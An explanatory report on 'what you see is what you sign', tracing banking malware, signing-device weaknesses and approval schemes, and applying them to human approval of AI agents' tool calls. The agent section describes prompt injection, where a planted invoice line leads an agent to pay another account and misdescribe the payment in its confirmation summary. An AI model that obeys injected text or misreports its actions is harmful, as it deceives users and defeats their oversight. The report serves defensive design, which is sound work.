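# What you see is what you sign: lessons from bank payments and crypto wallets for approving AI agents' actions

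## The gap between what is shown and what is authorised

"What you see is what you sign" means that when a person approves something electronically, such as a bank payment, a contract or a command to a computer, the content on their screen matches what the approval authorises. Suppose a customer's screen shows "Pay 100 euros to Anna" and the customer presses Approve, but the browser sends the bank data that specifies 5,000 euros and a stranger's account. The bank's computer receives that data but no picture of the screen, so it finds a valid approval from a real customer and pays the stranger.

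What the screen shows can differ from the data the user authorises because software produces the two separately. In *Display Security for Online Transactions*, Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang treat this as an ordinary risk for any computer that connects to the internet, even briefly, because malware can change both what the user sees and what the computer sends over the network.

Banks faced this problem when criminals planted software in customers' browsers that altered payments as they were sent. Cryptocurrency holders faced it when they approved transfers on devices that could not display them in readable form. It now arises with AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf and often ask for permission first.

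### Proof of identity and permission to pay

Authentication checks that a person is who they claim to be. Authorisation is that person's permission for a particular act. A password, a fingerprint or a six-digit code from a phone app authenticates the customer. None of them contains an amount or a payee, so none can show that the customer agreed to send 5,000 euros to a stranger.

In 2005, when banks were starting to adopt two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity on top of the password, the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted in *The Failure of Two-Factor Authentication* that it would not protect online accounts from fraudulent transactions. The Register's *Banks 'wasting millions' on two-factor authentication* (2005) described one of his scenarios, in which the customer's computer is infected with a Trojan, a malicious program that passes for a harmless one.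 After the customer logs in with every proof the bank demands, the Trojan makes its own transactions in the open session, and the bank loses money even though it identified the customer correctly.

In *More on Two-Factor Authentication*, Schneier (2005) recommended the technique against guessed and stolen passwords, but argued that bank fraud stems from "poorly authenticated transactions", which a better login does not fix. He pointed to credit cards, where shop clerks barely glance at the signature and the card companies spend their security money on checking the transaction.

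Requiring a fresh code for every payment limits what a Trojan can do. Peter de Rooij, in a comment under Schneier's essay, wrote that most European banks, as far as he knew, authenticated the customer at login and again for each transaction. He argued that if banks also prevented the reuse of old proofs, a Trojan could replace a payment but could not add one. In the example of Anna, one replacement is enough, because the customer types a fresh code to pay her and the Trojan attaches it to the 5,000-euro payment instead. To prevent this, the code has to depend on the payment itself. Producing such a code is usually called transaction signing.

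### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Transaction signing uses a few cryptographic tools, and the simplest is the hash function. It turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, compares the hash to a fingerprint of a file or message. Nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to an input that produces it, or find two different inputs with the same hash. A bank that holds the hash of "100 euros, Anna" can detect any change to the amount or the name by computing the hash again. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who can change both the payment and the stored hash can replace the hash with one that matches the new payment.

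A message authentication code adds a secret key, shared by the bank and a device the customer holds. The device combines the key with the payment details to produce a short code, and the bank repeats the calculation on the details it received. If the two codes differ, the details have changed or the sender does not have the key. According to NIST's glossary entry *message authentication code (MAC)*, the method reveals both accidental and deliberate changes but does not provide "non-repudiation", meaning proof that a party cannot later disown. The bank also has the key, so it could have made the code itself. An attacker might also resubmit an old payment with its code. In *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen recommend including a number that never repeats, such as a counter or the time.

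A digital signature replaces the shared key with a private key, which the signer keeps, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. The signer's computer uses the private key to perform a calculation on the document, usually on its hash, and anyone can check the result with the public key. Because the bank never holds the private key, it could not have forged the signature. The drawback, as Kiljan and colleagues note, is that looking after the keys becomes complicated. Writers on banking often say "sign" for any of these methods, including Kiljan and colleagues, who define a signature as data used to verify the origin and integrity of other data.

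*Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* (Schneier, 2000) argues that a digital signature proves only that the private key was in some computer when the signature was calculated. Schneier imagines a signer, Alice, who tells a court that her key signed a document she never saw. An expert witness would have to concede that she might be right, because someone could easily write a program that displays one message and signs another. "I am not signing anything; my computer is," Schneier writes. Keeping the key in a secure chip would not help Alice, because the chip still depends on the untrusted computer for all its input and output.

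### Where the phrase comes from

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, the founder and the chief technology officer of the Danish security company Cryptomathic, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998, according to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*. Their article, "WYSIWYS? – What you see is what you sign?", dealt with legally binding digital signatures for European projects. Ten years later, Audun Jøsang and Bander AlFayyadh wrote in "Robust WYSIWYS" that a document should look the same on different computers, especially those used to sign it and to check the signature.

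That requirement was a response to the discovery that some ordinary office files could change what they displayed while their signatures stayed valid. Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002) looked for such files in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*. In one of their scenarios, an employee builds an expense form that shows modest expenses to the manager who approves it and large ones to the clerk who issues the cheque. The clerk checks the manager's signature, sees that it is valid, and pays the larger sum.

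Kain and colleagues built files that could display different content after being signed. In Microsoft Word, they inserted a field that checked the date and displayed "I did not have" before the 16th of the month and "I did have" from then on. The file contained both versions from the start, so its bytes did not change and a signature over them stayed valid. They produced similar effects in Excel, PDF and HTML email. Several of the tricks made the program display a warning or ask whether to save changes, and some signing products resisted the attacks. Austrian law already addressed this danger by allowing only document formats without "dynamic changes" or "invisibilities".

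Even a static file can mislead a signer. Alsaid and Mitchell, in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, cite 2002 work by Jøsang and others in which font substitution gave one document different meanings on different computers. The most literal remedy they review is to convert the document into an image, which the signer views and signs. They judge that this works well but makes files larger and removes most of what makes an electronic document convenient.

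"What you see is what you sign" is not literally true. *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, by Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, points out that people digitally sign a string of bits, which they never see. They see one of its possible representations. The paper requires the representation shown to the signer to have the same meaning as the one shown to a later reader, on any computer and at any time after the signature. The two don't have to look identical. For example, a company does not refuse a faxed order because the print is poor, as long as the order is complete and unambiguous. The paper also requires the part of the signer's equipment that displays the document and the part that signs it to receive exactly the same bits.

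With payments, the "reader" at the far end is a bank's computer that carries out a transfer, so what the customer sees has to agree in meaning with that action. Kiljan and colleagues describe how banks arrange this. The customer enters the payment on a computer that the bank does not trust, which passes it to the bank. The bank then sends the main details it received, with a one-time code, over a secure channel to a separate device that the customer holds. The customer types the code into the computer only if those details match what they meant to pay. In the example, the device would show 5,000 euros and a stranger's account, and a customer who noticed would not enter the code.

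### AI agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program that produces a chatbot's text, connected to software that lets it act, for instance by reading files, running commands or calling services over the network. To act, the model makes a tool call, a structured request that contains the name of a tool and its parameters, the values the tool will receive. A call to a payment tool might contain an account number, the amount 5000 and the currency EUR. Software around the model then runs the tool with those values. The model can also describe the action to its user in a sentence such as "I am paying Anna the 100 euros you owe her." This description is separate from the tool call, and nothing in the software forces it to match the parameters.

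What is shown and what is authorised may differ by mistake or because someone wants them to. A model receives both its user's instructions and the material it works on as text, and it does not reliably keep them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. An invoice could contain a line telling the agent to pay a different account and to describe the payment as Anna's. Developers train models to resist such text, but according to *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026), this lowers the risk without removing it.

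Weng applies the signature literature's principle to agents that ask before they act. Many coding agents show a confirmation box before running a sensitive command, and the agent writes the summary in the box. A user who relies on that summary is worse off than a bank customer with a separate device, because the bank can send the details it received through a channel the malware does not control, whereas the agent under attack writes the summary. Weng therefore assumes an attacker who controls everything the agent produces, including its reasoning, tool calls and summaries, and asks what a trustworthy approval would then require.

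### Four requirements

The same needs recur in all three settings, and they come down to four:

1. The attacker cannot alter the display.
2. The display carries a readable rendering made from the real data, meaning the data that will take effect.
3. The person reads the rendering and understands it.
4. The approval is valid for that data and for nothing else.

Weng's list of requirements overlaps with this one but splits the rendering requirement in two. A trusted component must compute the rendering from the action itself, and the rendering must highlight the facts that bear on security, such as where data will go or whether a deletion is permanent. Weng also requires that the agent be unable to press the Approve button, which is a sensible addition to the requirement for an unalterable display. Weng leaves human understanding out of scope, arguing that a technical mechanism can guarantee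 only a faithful presentation. That limit is fair for an engineering paper, but this report includes comprehension among its requirements because an approval gives no protection if nobody understood it.

One infected computer will often break several of them at once. Each can also fail while the other three hold.

Malware can alter the display even when the payment software works correctly. Suppose the software correctly displays a payment to a stranger, but malware covers it with "100 euros to Anna". The customer reads those words carefully and understands them, but the approval is valid only for the payment to the stranger.

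A secure screen does not help if it receives the wrong text. If a tamper-proof device displayed an agent's own description of its action, it could show "Pay Anna 100 euros" while the tool call named someone else. Some devices cannot show the details at all. The people who approved the transaction behind the 2025 theft from the crypto exchange Bybit used hardware devices that could not display its contents in readable form.

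When the technology works as intended, the person approving the payment is the weak point. Alzomai and colleagues examine banks that text the payment details and a code to the customer's phone. If malware has changed the account number, the message correctly shows the changed number. The theft still succeeds if the customer copies the code without noticing the change, which is more likely because comparing long numbers at every payment is tedious. An accurate display also doesn't protect a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to make the payment.

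Timing is the usual problem with the fourth requirement. Alsaid and Mitchell describe malicious code that changes a document after the signer last looks at it but before they sign. A payment code that works for any payment has the same weakness, since the customer may read correct details about Anna while an attacker uses the code for a different payment. EU law addresses this by requiring dynamic linking for remote payments, so that each code is tied to one amount and one payee. For agents, Weng built a prototype that records a hash of the action the user approved and blocks any other action from running under that approval.

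## How malware in the browser changes a payment the customer approves

A man-in-the-browser attack uses malware in the customer's web browser to change a payment. Schneier describes the malware as getting between the customer and the bank's website, where it can alter both what the customer sees and what the customer enters. The name comes from the older "man in the middle" attack, in which a criminal sets up a fake bank website and passes the customer's details on to the real one. A careful customer might notice the fake site's address, but in a man-in-the-browser attack the customer logs in at the bank's real address.

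In an October 2005 comment on Schneier's *Scandinavian Attack Against Two-Factor Authentication* (2005), Augusto Paes de Barros reported that he had demonstrated a Trojan that changed the destination account of transfers at one internet bank. He wrote that it did not have to steal a password or a code because "the user was authenticating the bogus transaction".

### From infection to the forged statement

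In 2007, *Secure Input for Web Applications*, by Szydlowski, Kruegel and Kirda, described an imaginary attack that closely resembled recent ones on Austrian banks. The criminals email a link to thousands of people. One of them, John, opens it in an outdated version of Internet Explorer, and the page exploits a flaw in the browser to install a Trojan. The Trojan is a Browser Helper Object, an add-on that Internet Explorer loads every time it starts. It can detect which sites John visits and change the contents of any page.

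Most people who open such a link are not infected. The Israeli security company Finjan found in 2009 that criminals using a Trojan called URLzone had lured about 90,000 people to their sites and infected about 6,400 of them, or 7%, according to Dark Reading's *New Trojan Evades Banks' Anti-Fraud Systems*.

Once installed, the malware stays inactive until the customer opens the site of a bank it recognises. SilentBanker, a Trojan that the security company Symantec described in January 2008, could recognise the sites of 400 banks in many countries, and its operators often updated its settings, according to Virus Bulletin's *Phishing danger increases as Storm botnet is hired out* (2008).

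When the customer enters a payment of 100 euros to Anna, the malware changes the outgoing request to send 5,000 euros to a stranger's account but leaves the form on the screen unchanged.

A bank may ask the customer to confirm a payment on a page filled in from the request it received. That page will show the altered account details unless the malware changes the page too. *The Emerging Threat Landscape*, a presentation for Symantec (Ramzan, 2008), describes how SilentBanker did this by putting the original payee's details back on the confirmation page. The bank sent a password to the customer's mobile phone, and the customer typed it in to complete the transaction. Even a customer who checked the page carefully first would have seen nothing wrong.

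URLzone also forged the online account statement and balance, which would otherwise have revealed the theft. In one case the criminals took 8,576 euros and the Trojan displayed a transfer of 53.94 euros. CBS News reported that it could also erase the theft from the list of account activity and show the balance the customer expected. If Anna's friend had 8,000 euros before the payment, the bank's records would now show 3,000 and the screen 7,900. According to Dark Reading, the victim could discover the theft only by logging in from an uninfected computer, though a cash machine or a paper statement would presumably have revealed it too. The criminals moved the money through "money mules", people recruited online to receive it and wire it on, usually abroad, for a commission.

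### Why encryption, passwords and one-time codes fail

Banks encrypt the connection between the browser and their website so that nobody on the network can read or change a payment. But malware in the browser changes the payment before the browser encrypts it, so the encryption protects the altered payment on its way to the bank. The malware also changes the bank's reply after the browser decrypts it and before the customer sees it. Szydlowski and colleagues point out that the bank cannot tell whether it is dealing with the customer or with a malicious program acting in the customer's name.

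A stronger password makes no difference, because the malware acts after the customer has logged in.

One-time codes stop a thief who has only a used code, since each code works once. Many banks mailed customers a paper list of these codes, called transaction numbers or TANs, and the customer typed in one per payment. When fake websites began tricking customers into revealing unused numbers, some European banks started asking for a particular number on the list, such as the 37th. Szydlowski and colleagues judged these indexed lists just as vulnerable to malware on the customer's computer as the old ones, because the numbers have no relation to the payment.

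Codes that expire quickly have the same weakness. Schneier's *Hacking Two-Factor Authentication* (2009) quoted a report of a theft from Ferma, a company that used a small device to generate a new six-digit code every 30 or 60 seconds. Thieves had adapted by using Trojans that could send transactions to the bank while the account holder was online. A 30-second expiry doesn't stop such a program, because it is already running when the customer types the code.

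Szydlowski and colleagues proposed a remedy that required only paper. The bank mails each customer a secret book of simple calculations and, for each payment, picks one for the customer to perform on the payee's account number. In their example, the customer wants to pay account 980.243.276, but the Trojan sends the bank 276.173.862. The chosen calculation is to multiply the fourth digit by the eighth and add 17. The customer gets 2 × 7 + 17 = 31. The bank gets 1 × 6 + 17 = 23 from the number it received, so it refuses the payment.

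This sum is a weak check because any account number with a 2 and a 7 in those positions would pass. Few customers would want to do arithmetic to pay a bill, either. But the code depends on the payee, so the Trojan can no longer attach it to just any other payment.

### What SilentBanker, URLzone and Zeus did

SilentBanker could reroute payments at only some of the 400 banks on its list, according to Virus Bulletin. At most of the others, it used ordinary fake login pages to steal passwords. The length of the list therefore overstates how dangerous SilentBanker was, and it doesn't indicate how much money the criminals took.

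URLzone had a much smaller reach, but Finjan could say how much was stolen. *Researchers Expose Sophisticated Banking Trojan Linked to Thefts* (Prince, 2009) reports that the gang using it stole about 300,000 euros from German bank accounts from 11 August to 1 September 2009.

The largest losses came from Zeus, a family of malware that had appeared by 2007. In October 2010 the FBI said that a gang using specialised versions of Zeus had tried to steal $220 million and had succeeded in stealing $70 million. The thefts took place over 18 months and hit hundreds of small and mid-sized American businesses, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Ukraine detains 5 individuals tied to 70 million in ebanking heists* (2010).

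Criminals using one such version, Jabber Zeus, sometimes set up payments themselves instead of waiting for the customer to make one they could alter. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes how the malware rewrote the bank's page to capture the one-time code as the customer entered it, and alerted the gang by instant message. The criminals then got into the company's account and added dozens of money mules to its payroll. Lawrence Baldwin, an investigator who had gained access to the gang's chat server, explained that the alerts helped them pick out, from many stolen passwords, those for commercial accounts with two-factor authentication, which held the most money.

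A later version, Gameover Zeus, emerged around September 2011. When American and foreign authorities disrupted it in 2014, security researchers estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, and the FBI put the losses at more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014). In *Deputy Attorney General James Cole Delivers Remarks at Press Conference*, Cole (2014) said that one fraudulent transfer came to $6.9 million and that the software either initiated wire transfers or redirected them. The loss total covers both, so it does not separate out payments that customers had approved and the malware then altered.

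Cole added that small businesses usually lacked the legal protection that consumers had against such losses. Some went to court. *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) cites Patco Construction, which lost more than half a million dollars in 2009 from its account at a bank that did not verify individual transactions. Patco successfully sued the bank, arguing that its security was commercially unreasonable.

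### Eurograbber and the infected phone

By 2012, banks in several European countries were texting the payment details and the TAN to the customer's phone, out of reach of malware on the computer. That year, the criminals behind the Eurograbber campaign got around this by infecting the phone too.

The criminals first infected the customer's computer with a version of Zeus. When the customer visited the bank's site, the malware prompted them for details of their phone, on the pretext of installing new security software. The criminals used these details to get malware onto the phone too. Zeus could then create a transfer in the customer's banking session without any action by the customer. The bank texted the transfer details and the TAN as usual. The malware on the phone intercepted the message and relayed the TAN to Zeus, which used it to confirm the transfer.

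The security company Check Point discovered the campaign with another firm, Versafe, and estimated that the attackers stole more than 36 million euros from more than 30,000 customers, an average of about 1,200 euros each. Single transfers ranged from 500 to 250,000 euros. The phone malware had versions for Android and BlackBerry. In *Inside Eurograbber*, Check Point's UK head, Greer-King, wrote that the fraudulent transfers looked perfectly legitimate to the banks, which helped the campaign go undetected.

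The banks had sent accurate details through a separate channel, but the customers never got to read them. Criminals using SilentBanker had still needed a customer to type in the code. Alhanahnah and Chadwick concluded that customers should confirm payments on a separate device that cannot accept software downloads, which rules out ordinary mobile phones.

They also explained why a bank might hesitate to pay for card readers. They assumed, conservatively, that a tenth of the eurozone's 332 million people banked online, which put Eurograbber's thefts at about one euro per online customer. A suitable reader sold for 15 euros. The comparison counts only one campaign, and a reader would last for years, but it shows why banks were interested in defences that required no new equipment.

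### Fraud monitoring

For years, Schneier's response to these attacks was that banks should "authenticate the transaction, not the person". A reader of his 2012 post complained that he never explained how, which was a reasonable objection because banks can do this in very different ways. A bank can require a code that depends on the payment, as in the book of sums, or it can judge whether a payment looks fraudulent without involving the customer.

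In *Fighting Fraudulent Transactions* (2006), Schneier praised banks that had begun to monitor accounts in this way. Some used fixed rules, such as always treating a login from Romania as suspect if the customer was from Nebraska. Others added up points for each unusual feature and acted when the score passed a threshold, typically by telephoning the customer, a response Schneier endorsed.

Monitoring does not rely on what the customer sees. Schneier (2009) concluded from URLzone, in *Malware that Forges Bank Statements*, that banks cannot rely on customers to detect fraud. A customer looking at a forged statement sees nothing to report, but the bank's records are correct, and its software can search them for odd payments.

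The rule about Romania is useless against malware on the customer's own computer. The Jabber Zeus gang could relay its logins through the victim's infected PC, so that the bank saw the customer's usual internet address, and could also imitate the customer's device. If the malware alters a payment during the customer's own session, there is no second login to examine. The bank can then look for suspicious signs only in the payment itself, such as an unusual amount, unusual timing or an unfamiliar payee.

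URLzone's operators had prepared for this too. The Trojan checked the victim's balance, kept each theft between a minimum and a maximum, varied the amounts at random and left some money in the account, as The Register (2009) and Dark Reading reported. The criminals used each money mule's account only once or twice, so blocking a known account did little to help a bank.

Criminals also defeated the telephone calls that banks used to check payments. Alhanahnah and Chadwick describe fraudsters who tricked customers into revealing details of their telephone accounts, then posed as the customers to get the telephone company to divert their calls. When the bank rang, an accomplice answered and confirmed the payment. A modified version of Zeus collected the necessary telephone details automatically.

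Monitoring still has some value. The gang that stole $70 million had tried to steal $220 million, so it failed to get about two-thirds of the money. The totals do not show how much of that was due to the banks' software and how much to alert customers, nervous mules or warnings from investigators such as Baldwin. Even when monitoring fails to catch a thief, it makes his work harder, because he has to keep each theft small enough to look normal.

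### How common the malware is now

The most recent official evidence from Europe covers fraudulent payments rather than infected computers. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from 3.5 billion euros in 2023 to 4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all transactions (EBA, 2025). They found that strong customer authentication, the EU's requirement for at least two proofs of identity, still worked against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop.

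Man-in-the-browser attacks alter bank transfers. In nearly all the reporting countries, the dominant type of bank transfer fraud was manipulation of the payer, in which a fraudster persuades the customer to send the money. It made up more than half of the losses, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Criminals now seem to take more from bank accounts by persuading customers to send money than by secretly altering their payments.

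Banking malware may still be common on computers and phones. A criminal who makes a payment with a stolen password may have got it from malware, and the type of fraud alone would not reveal this. Malware can also trick customers into making the payment themselves. *New Bank-Fraud Trojan* (Schneier, 2011) relays a warning from the German federal police about a Trojan that altered the customer's displayed balance to include a large payment supposedly received by mistake. It displayed a message that the bank had frozen the account until the customer returned the money, along with a transfer form already filled in with the criminal's account number. A customer who believed the message would approve the same payment that the bank received, so a code that depended on the amount and the payee would be correct.

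## Signing devices with their own screen

If each code depends on the amount and the payee, the customer needs to check them somewhere other than the computer's screen, which criminals can alter remotely if the computer is infected. Many European banks therefore gave customers a small device with its own display and keypad. The customer inserts a bank card, whose chip holds a secret key that the bank also has. To alter the device's display, criminals would need physical access to it. That makes such an attack unlikely, according to *Man-in-the-Middle-Angriffe auf das chipTAN comfort-Verfahren im Online-Banking* (2009), a study of one of these systems by the German security company RedTeam Pentesting.

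### How a payment passes through the device

The system RedTeam studied, chipTAN comfort, was then new to customers of Germany's savings banks. A payment to Anna goes through these steps:

1. The customer enters 100 euros and Anna's account number on the bank's website, and the browser sends them to the bank.
2. The website displays five bars that flicker between black and white. The flickering encodes the amount and account number that the bank received.
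3. The customer holds the device up to the screen, and five light sensors on its back read the pattern.
4. The device displays the account number and the amount, and the customer confirms each one.
5. The device produces a code that is valid only for this payment, and the customer types it into the website.
6. The bank repeats the calculation on the payment it received and carries out the payment if the codes match.

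If malware has changed the payment to 5,000 euros for a stranger, the flickering bars encode the stranger's details and the device displays them. The malware could replace the bars with a pattern that encodes Anna's details, so that the device displays the payment the customer expects. But the device would then compute the code from Anna's details, and the bank would reject that code for a payment to the stranger. The malware can't compute the right code itself because it doesn't have the card's key.

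*Designed to Fail*, a 2012 analysis of a Dutch bank's device by Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues, sets two conditions for this kind of protection. The signed data must always include the text on the display, and the device must sign only after the customer has agreed.

The device does not have to check who sent the text, because the customer sees any false payment a criminal sends and can refuse it. But if the device displays anything it receives, a fraudster could still use it to deceive the customer. IBM's ZTIC, a small USB device, avoids this by setting up its own secure connection to the bank, so that it receives messages only from there. This makes the device more complicated, because it has to store keys and do more cryptography.

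### British readers and the eight-digit number

A device that could display a whole transaction and sign it typically cost $100 or more, according to *Optimised to Fail* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009). British banks chose cheaper devices. The card readers that NatWest and Barclays gave away could not receive data from the computer, so the customer typed it in. The banks kept the system's design secret, and Drimer and colleagues worked it out by recording and imitating the messages between cards and readers.

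To make a payment, a NatWest customer copied an eight-digit number, or challenge, from the website into the reader. The first four digits were random and the last four came from the payee's account number. The reader displayed a code, which the customer typed into the website. The code did not depend on the amount, so a Trojan could change a payment to Anna from 100 euros to 5,000 without affecting the code. A criminal whose account number ended in the same four digits as Anna's could also receive the payment instead of her.

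A NatWest customer who knew what the last four digits meant could compare them with Anna's account number. But at many banks, Blom and colleagues point out, the whole challenge is a random number. Suppose the customer enters the payment to Anna, and the Trojan sends the bank the payment to the stranger instead. The bank replies with the challenge 48210937, and the Trojan displays it on the page that confirms Anna's payment. The customer types it into the reader and copies the code back. Because the bank issued that challenge for the stranger's payment, the code approves that payment. Nobody has tampered with the reader, but it displayed nothing about the payment that the customer could have checked.

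When the amount is high or the payee is new, some banks also require the customer to type in the amount, or perhaps the last eight digits of the payee's account number. But the infected computer displays the instructions. If the stranger's account number ends in 73305518, the Trojan can present those digits as a second random challenge, and the customer cannot tell the difference.

Barclays had a better design, in which customers always typed the payee's account number and the amount into the reader. But the reader asked for the account number with the prompt "REF:". Drimer and colleagues thought such vague prompts would make it easier for a fake website to persuade customers to enter a criminal's account number.

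They also found that a code generated for one purpose could be accepted for another. The card's calculation had one field for the amount and another that held either the payee's account number or a challenge. When the customer answered a challenge, the reader set the amount to zero. The code for a £0 payment to account 48210937 was therefore the same as the answer to challenge 48210937. A fraudster could ask a wary customer to make a "test transaction" of £0 and use the resulting code to approve a real payment. The danger was small at the time because only the Barclays reader accepted a zero payment, and Barclays did not use challenges.

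The German standard of the period prevented this confusion. The number on the bank's website began with a prefix that determined which label the device displayed, such as "account number" or "IBAN" (the international form of an account number). The device included the prefix in its calculation, so a code the customer made under one label was invalid under another.

Another weakness was that Barclays did not include a fresh number from the bank in the calculation, so a criminal with a rigged card terminal in a shop could collect codes while a customer paid and use them later. NatWest included four random digits, which offered some protection but allowed only 10,000 possibilities. If the terminal collected codes for 100 random values and the criminal then requested 100 challenges from the bank, the chance of at least one match was about 63%.

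Customers could end up paying for these cost savings. British banks were liable for forged signatures, but the law gave victims of electronic fraud no equivalent protection, according to the University of Cambridge's *Chip Authentication Programme (CAP) vulnerabilities*. In a dispute, the bank in practice only had to claim that someone had used the card's chip and PIN, and a customer who had typed in a meaningless number would have used both.

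### chipTAN and the hidden payees

chipTAN displayed the amount and the full account number of an ordinary domestic transfer, so a careful customer could catch a changed payee. RedTeam Pentesting found that this was not true of collective transfers, in which the customer approves several payments with one code. For these, the device displayed only the total and the number of payments.

Suppose a customer pays Anna 100 euros, an electrician 400 and a landlord 900 in one batch, and the device displays only the total of 1,400 euros and the number of payments. If malware replaces all three account numbers with an attacker's and leaves the amounts alone, the display does not change, so the customer cannot detect the theft however carefully they read the screen.

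The summary on the device is accurate. The bank calculated it from the payments it will carry out, and malware did not alter it. It simply leaves out the payees, which are what the criminal changed. (EU law later set a specific rule for batches of payments.)

Kiljan (2017), in *Exploring, Expanding and Evaluating Usable Security in Online Banking*, describes the same problem at banks that include the total in a challenge. In his example, Alice sends 500 euros to Bob and 100 to Charlie, for a total of 600. An attacker who replaces Bob's account number leaves the total unchanged. The attacker can also change the two amounts to 599 and 1 and take almost everything. Kiljan argues that banks should not use totals for verification at all.

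Customers who never made collective transfers were also at risk. When a customer entered a single payment, RedTeam's malware created a collective transfer in the background, containing one payment of the same amount to the attacker. It displayed the flickering bars for this transfer and changed the website's instructions to say that the customer should check the amount and the number of payments, which were exactly what the device displayed. Even a customer who remembered that the device usually displayed an account number would have found the attack hard to spot, because the display matched the instructions.

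International account numbers (IBANs) allowed a third attack. An IBAN can have up to 34 characters, but the device displayed only six, the third, fourth and last four. The website told the customer which positions to compare. Malware could send the money to a different IBAN, find the six characters the device would display somewhere in the IBAN the customer had entered, and change the website's instructions to name those positions. RedTeam thought it very likely that a long IBAN would contain all six characters.

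RedTeam wrote working code for its attacks, which ran without human help once started. It did not report any use by criminals. It still preferred chipTAN to the numbered paper lists because the attacker could not change the amount unnoticed. It recommended that banks teach customers exactly what the device should display for each type of payment, which could help them spot the fake collective transfer and the altered IBAN instructions. For real collective transfers, the device would have to display more.

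Criminals got around chipTAN by deceiving the customer. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Tatanga attack exposes chipTAN weaknesses* describes a Trojan that got customers to generate a code, captured it when they entered it on the bank's site and used it for a fraudulent transfer. Like URLzone, it then forged the balance and the list of transactions. Amit Klein of the security company Trusteer said chipTAN had a reputation for being fairly secure because its codes depended on both the payment details and the card, but this attack showed how malware could get around it.

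### Image codes and the phone

Both the missing payees and the shortened IBANs came from sending or displaying too little information. Cronto, a British company, sold a system that put the payment details in a coloured image on the bank's website. The customer photographed the image with a phone or a special reader, which displayed the full details. Drimer and colleagues recommended this approach because it required neither typing nor a cable. Their paper discloses that Murdoch worked part-time for Cronto, but the system's advantage over an eight-digit number is clear.

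The Dutch bank Rabobank introduced a scanner that also used a camera and a coloured code. Kiljan explains how such a scanner can work when the bank creates the confirmation code instead of the device. The image contains the unencrypted payment details and an encrypted part with the confirmation code and a hash of the details. The scanner decrypts this part, hashes the payment details itself and displays an error if the two hashes differ, so malware cannot change the details or the code unnoticed. If the hashes match, the scanner displays the payment details and the code together, and the customer types the code into the website. A hurried customer can copy the code without reading the payment details.

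A phone is cheaper for the bank than a scanner, but it can run malware. Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg compared the two for photoTAN, a German system that uses image codes, in the security advice that accompanies the university's paper *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking*. They judged the scanner about as safe as chipTAN, provided the customer checks the displayed data, but did not say the same of the phone app.

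The danger is greater if the customer enters and approves the payment on the same phone. FAU's *AppTAN (In)Security* describes a 2015 attack on a bank's system that had one app for banking and another for the codes, but no independent screen. The attack intercepted the customer's payment and changed it before the customer confirmed it.

### The USB reader that signed without the customer

A USB cable also spares the customer the typing. ABN-AMRO, one of the three biggest Dutch banks, gave its customers the e.dentifier2, a reader that worked with or without a cable. It had a numeric keypad, OK and Cancel buttons and a display for up to 68 characters. The Swedish company Todos developed it, and Gemalto, which later acquired Todos, advertised it as "the most secure sign-what-you-see end-user device ever seen".

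Blom and colleagues examined the messages sent over the cable. When a customer approved a payment, the computer first made the reader prompt for the PIN. The card checked the PIN, and the computer then sent the reader a text to display and a random-looking number that stayed hidden from the customer. The customer read the text and pressed OK.

The reader should then have instructed the card to compute the code. Instead, it sent the computer a message that the customer had pressed OK, and waited for the computer's command to produce the code.

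Malware on the computer could send this command without waiting for the customer to press OK. The reader then obtained the code from the card and returned it. The command also cleared the display, so the payment details appeared for less than a second. The customer still had to enter a PIN, but did so before the details appeared. Blom and colleagues carried out the attack in a real online banking session, and the bank confirmed it from its own records.

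The cryptography worked. Changing the text or the hidden number also changed the data that the reader sent to the card for signing. The researchers tried to move part of the visible text into the hidden number without changing the signature, and failed. The reader met their first condition, that the signature must cover the displayed text, but not their second, that the customer must agree before the device signs.

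Blom and colleagues suspected that the mistake came from an extra feature that let the reader display messages longer than 68 characters in several parts. The customer pressed OK after each part, so OK sometimes meant "show me the next part" and sometimes "sign". The reader could not distinguish between the two, so its designers left the decision to the computer, even though it was the one component they had reason to distrust.

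No update to the computer's software could fix this, because malware could always send the command itself. The reader had to check for itself that the user had pressed OK. This required new readers but no new cards, and ABN-AMRO had millions of the old readers in use. The researchers told the bank as soon as they found the flaw, and its supplier developed an improved reader for release during 2012.

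They argued that better testing would have revealed the problem, because the reader accepted few types of message and a tester could have tried each one at every stage. Two years later, Chalupar, Peherstorfer and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Reverse Engineering using Lego®*, tested readers in a similar way, using a Lego robot to operate them. Their software worked out how each reader behaved from its responses to different sequences of inputs. It found the flaw in the old e.dentifier2 and confirmed that the new version did not have it.

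Even a reader that waited for OK did not tell the customer who would be paid. For one payment, Blom and colleagues recorded a text that showed only one domestic transaction, for 123 euros, and a prompt to confirm with OK. If a Trojan redirected Anna's 100 euros to a stranger, the display would be the same as for the real payment. RedTeam had found the same gap in chipTAN's collective transfers, but here it affected single payments as well.

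Two Swedish banks, Handelsbanken and SEB, issued USB readers with displays but did not use the displays to show payments. Handelsbanken's showed only a progress bar while the customer entered a PIN, and the payment details stayed on the computer. Blom and colleagues inferred that the bank did not consider malware in the browser a serious threat and used the USB cable only for convenience.

### What you enter is what you sign

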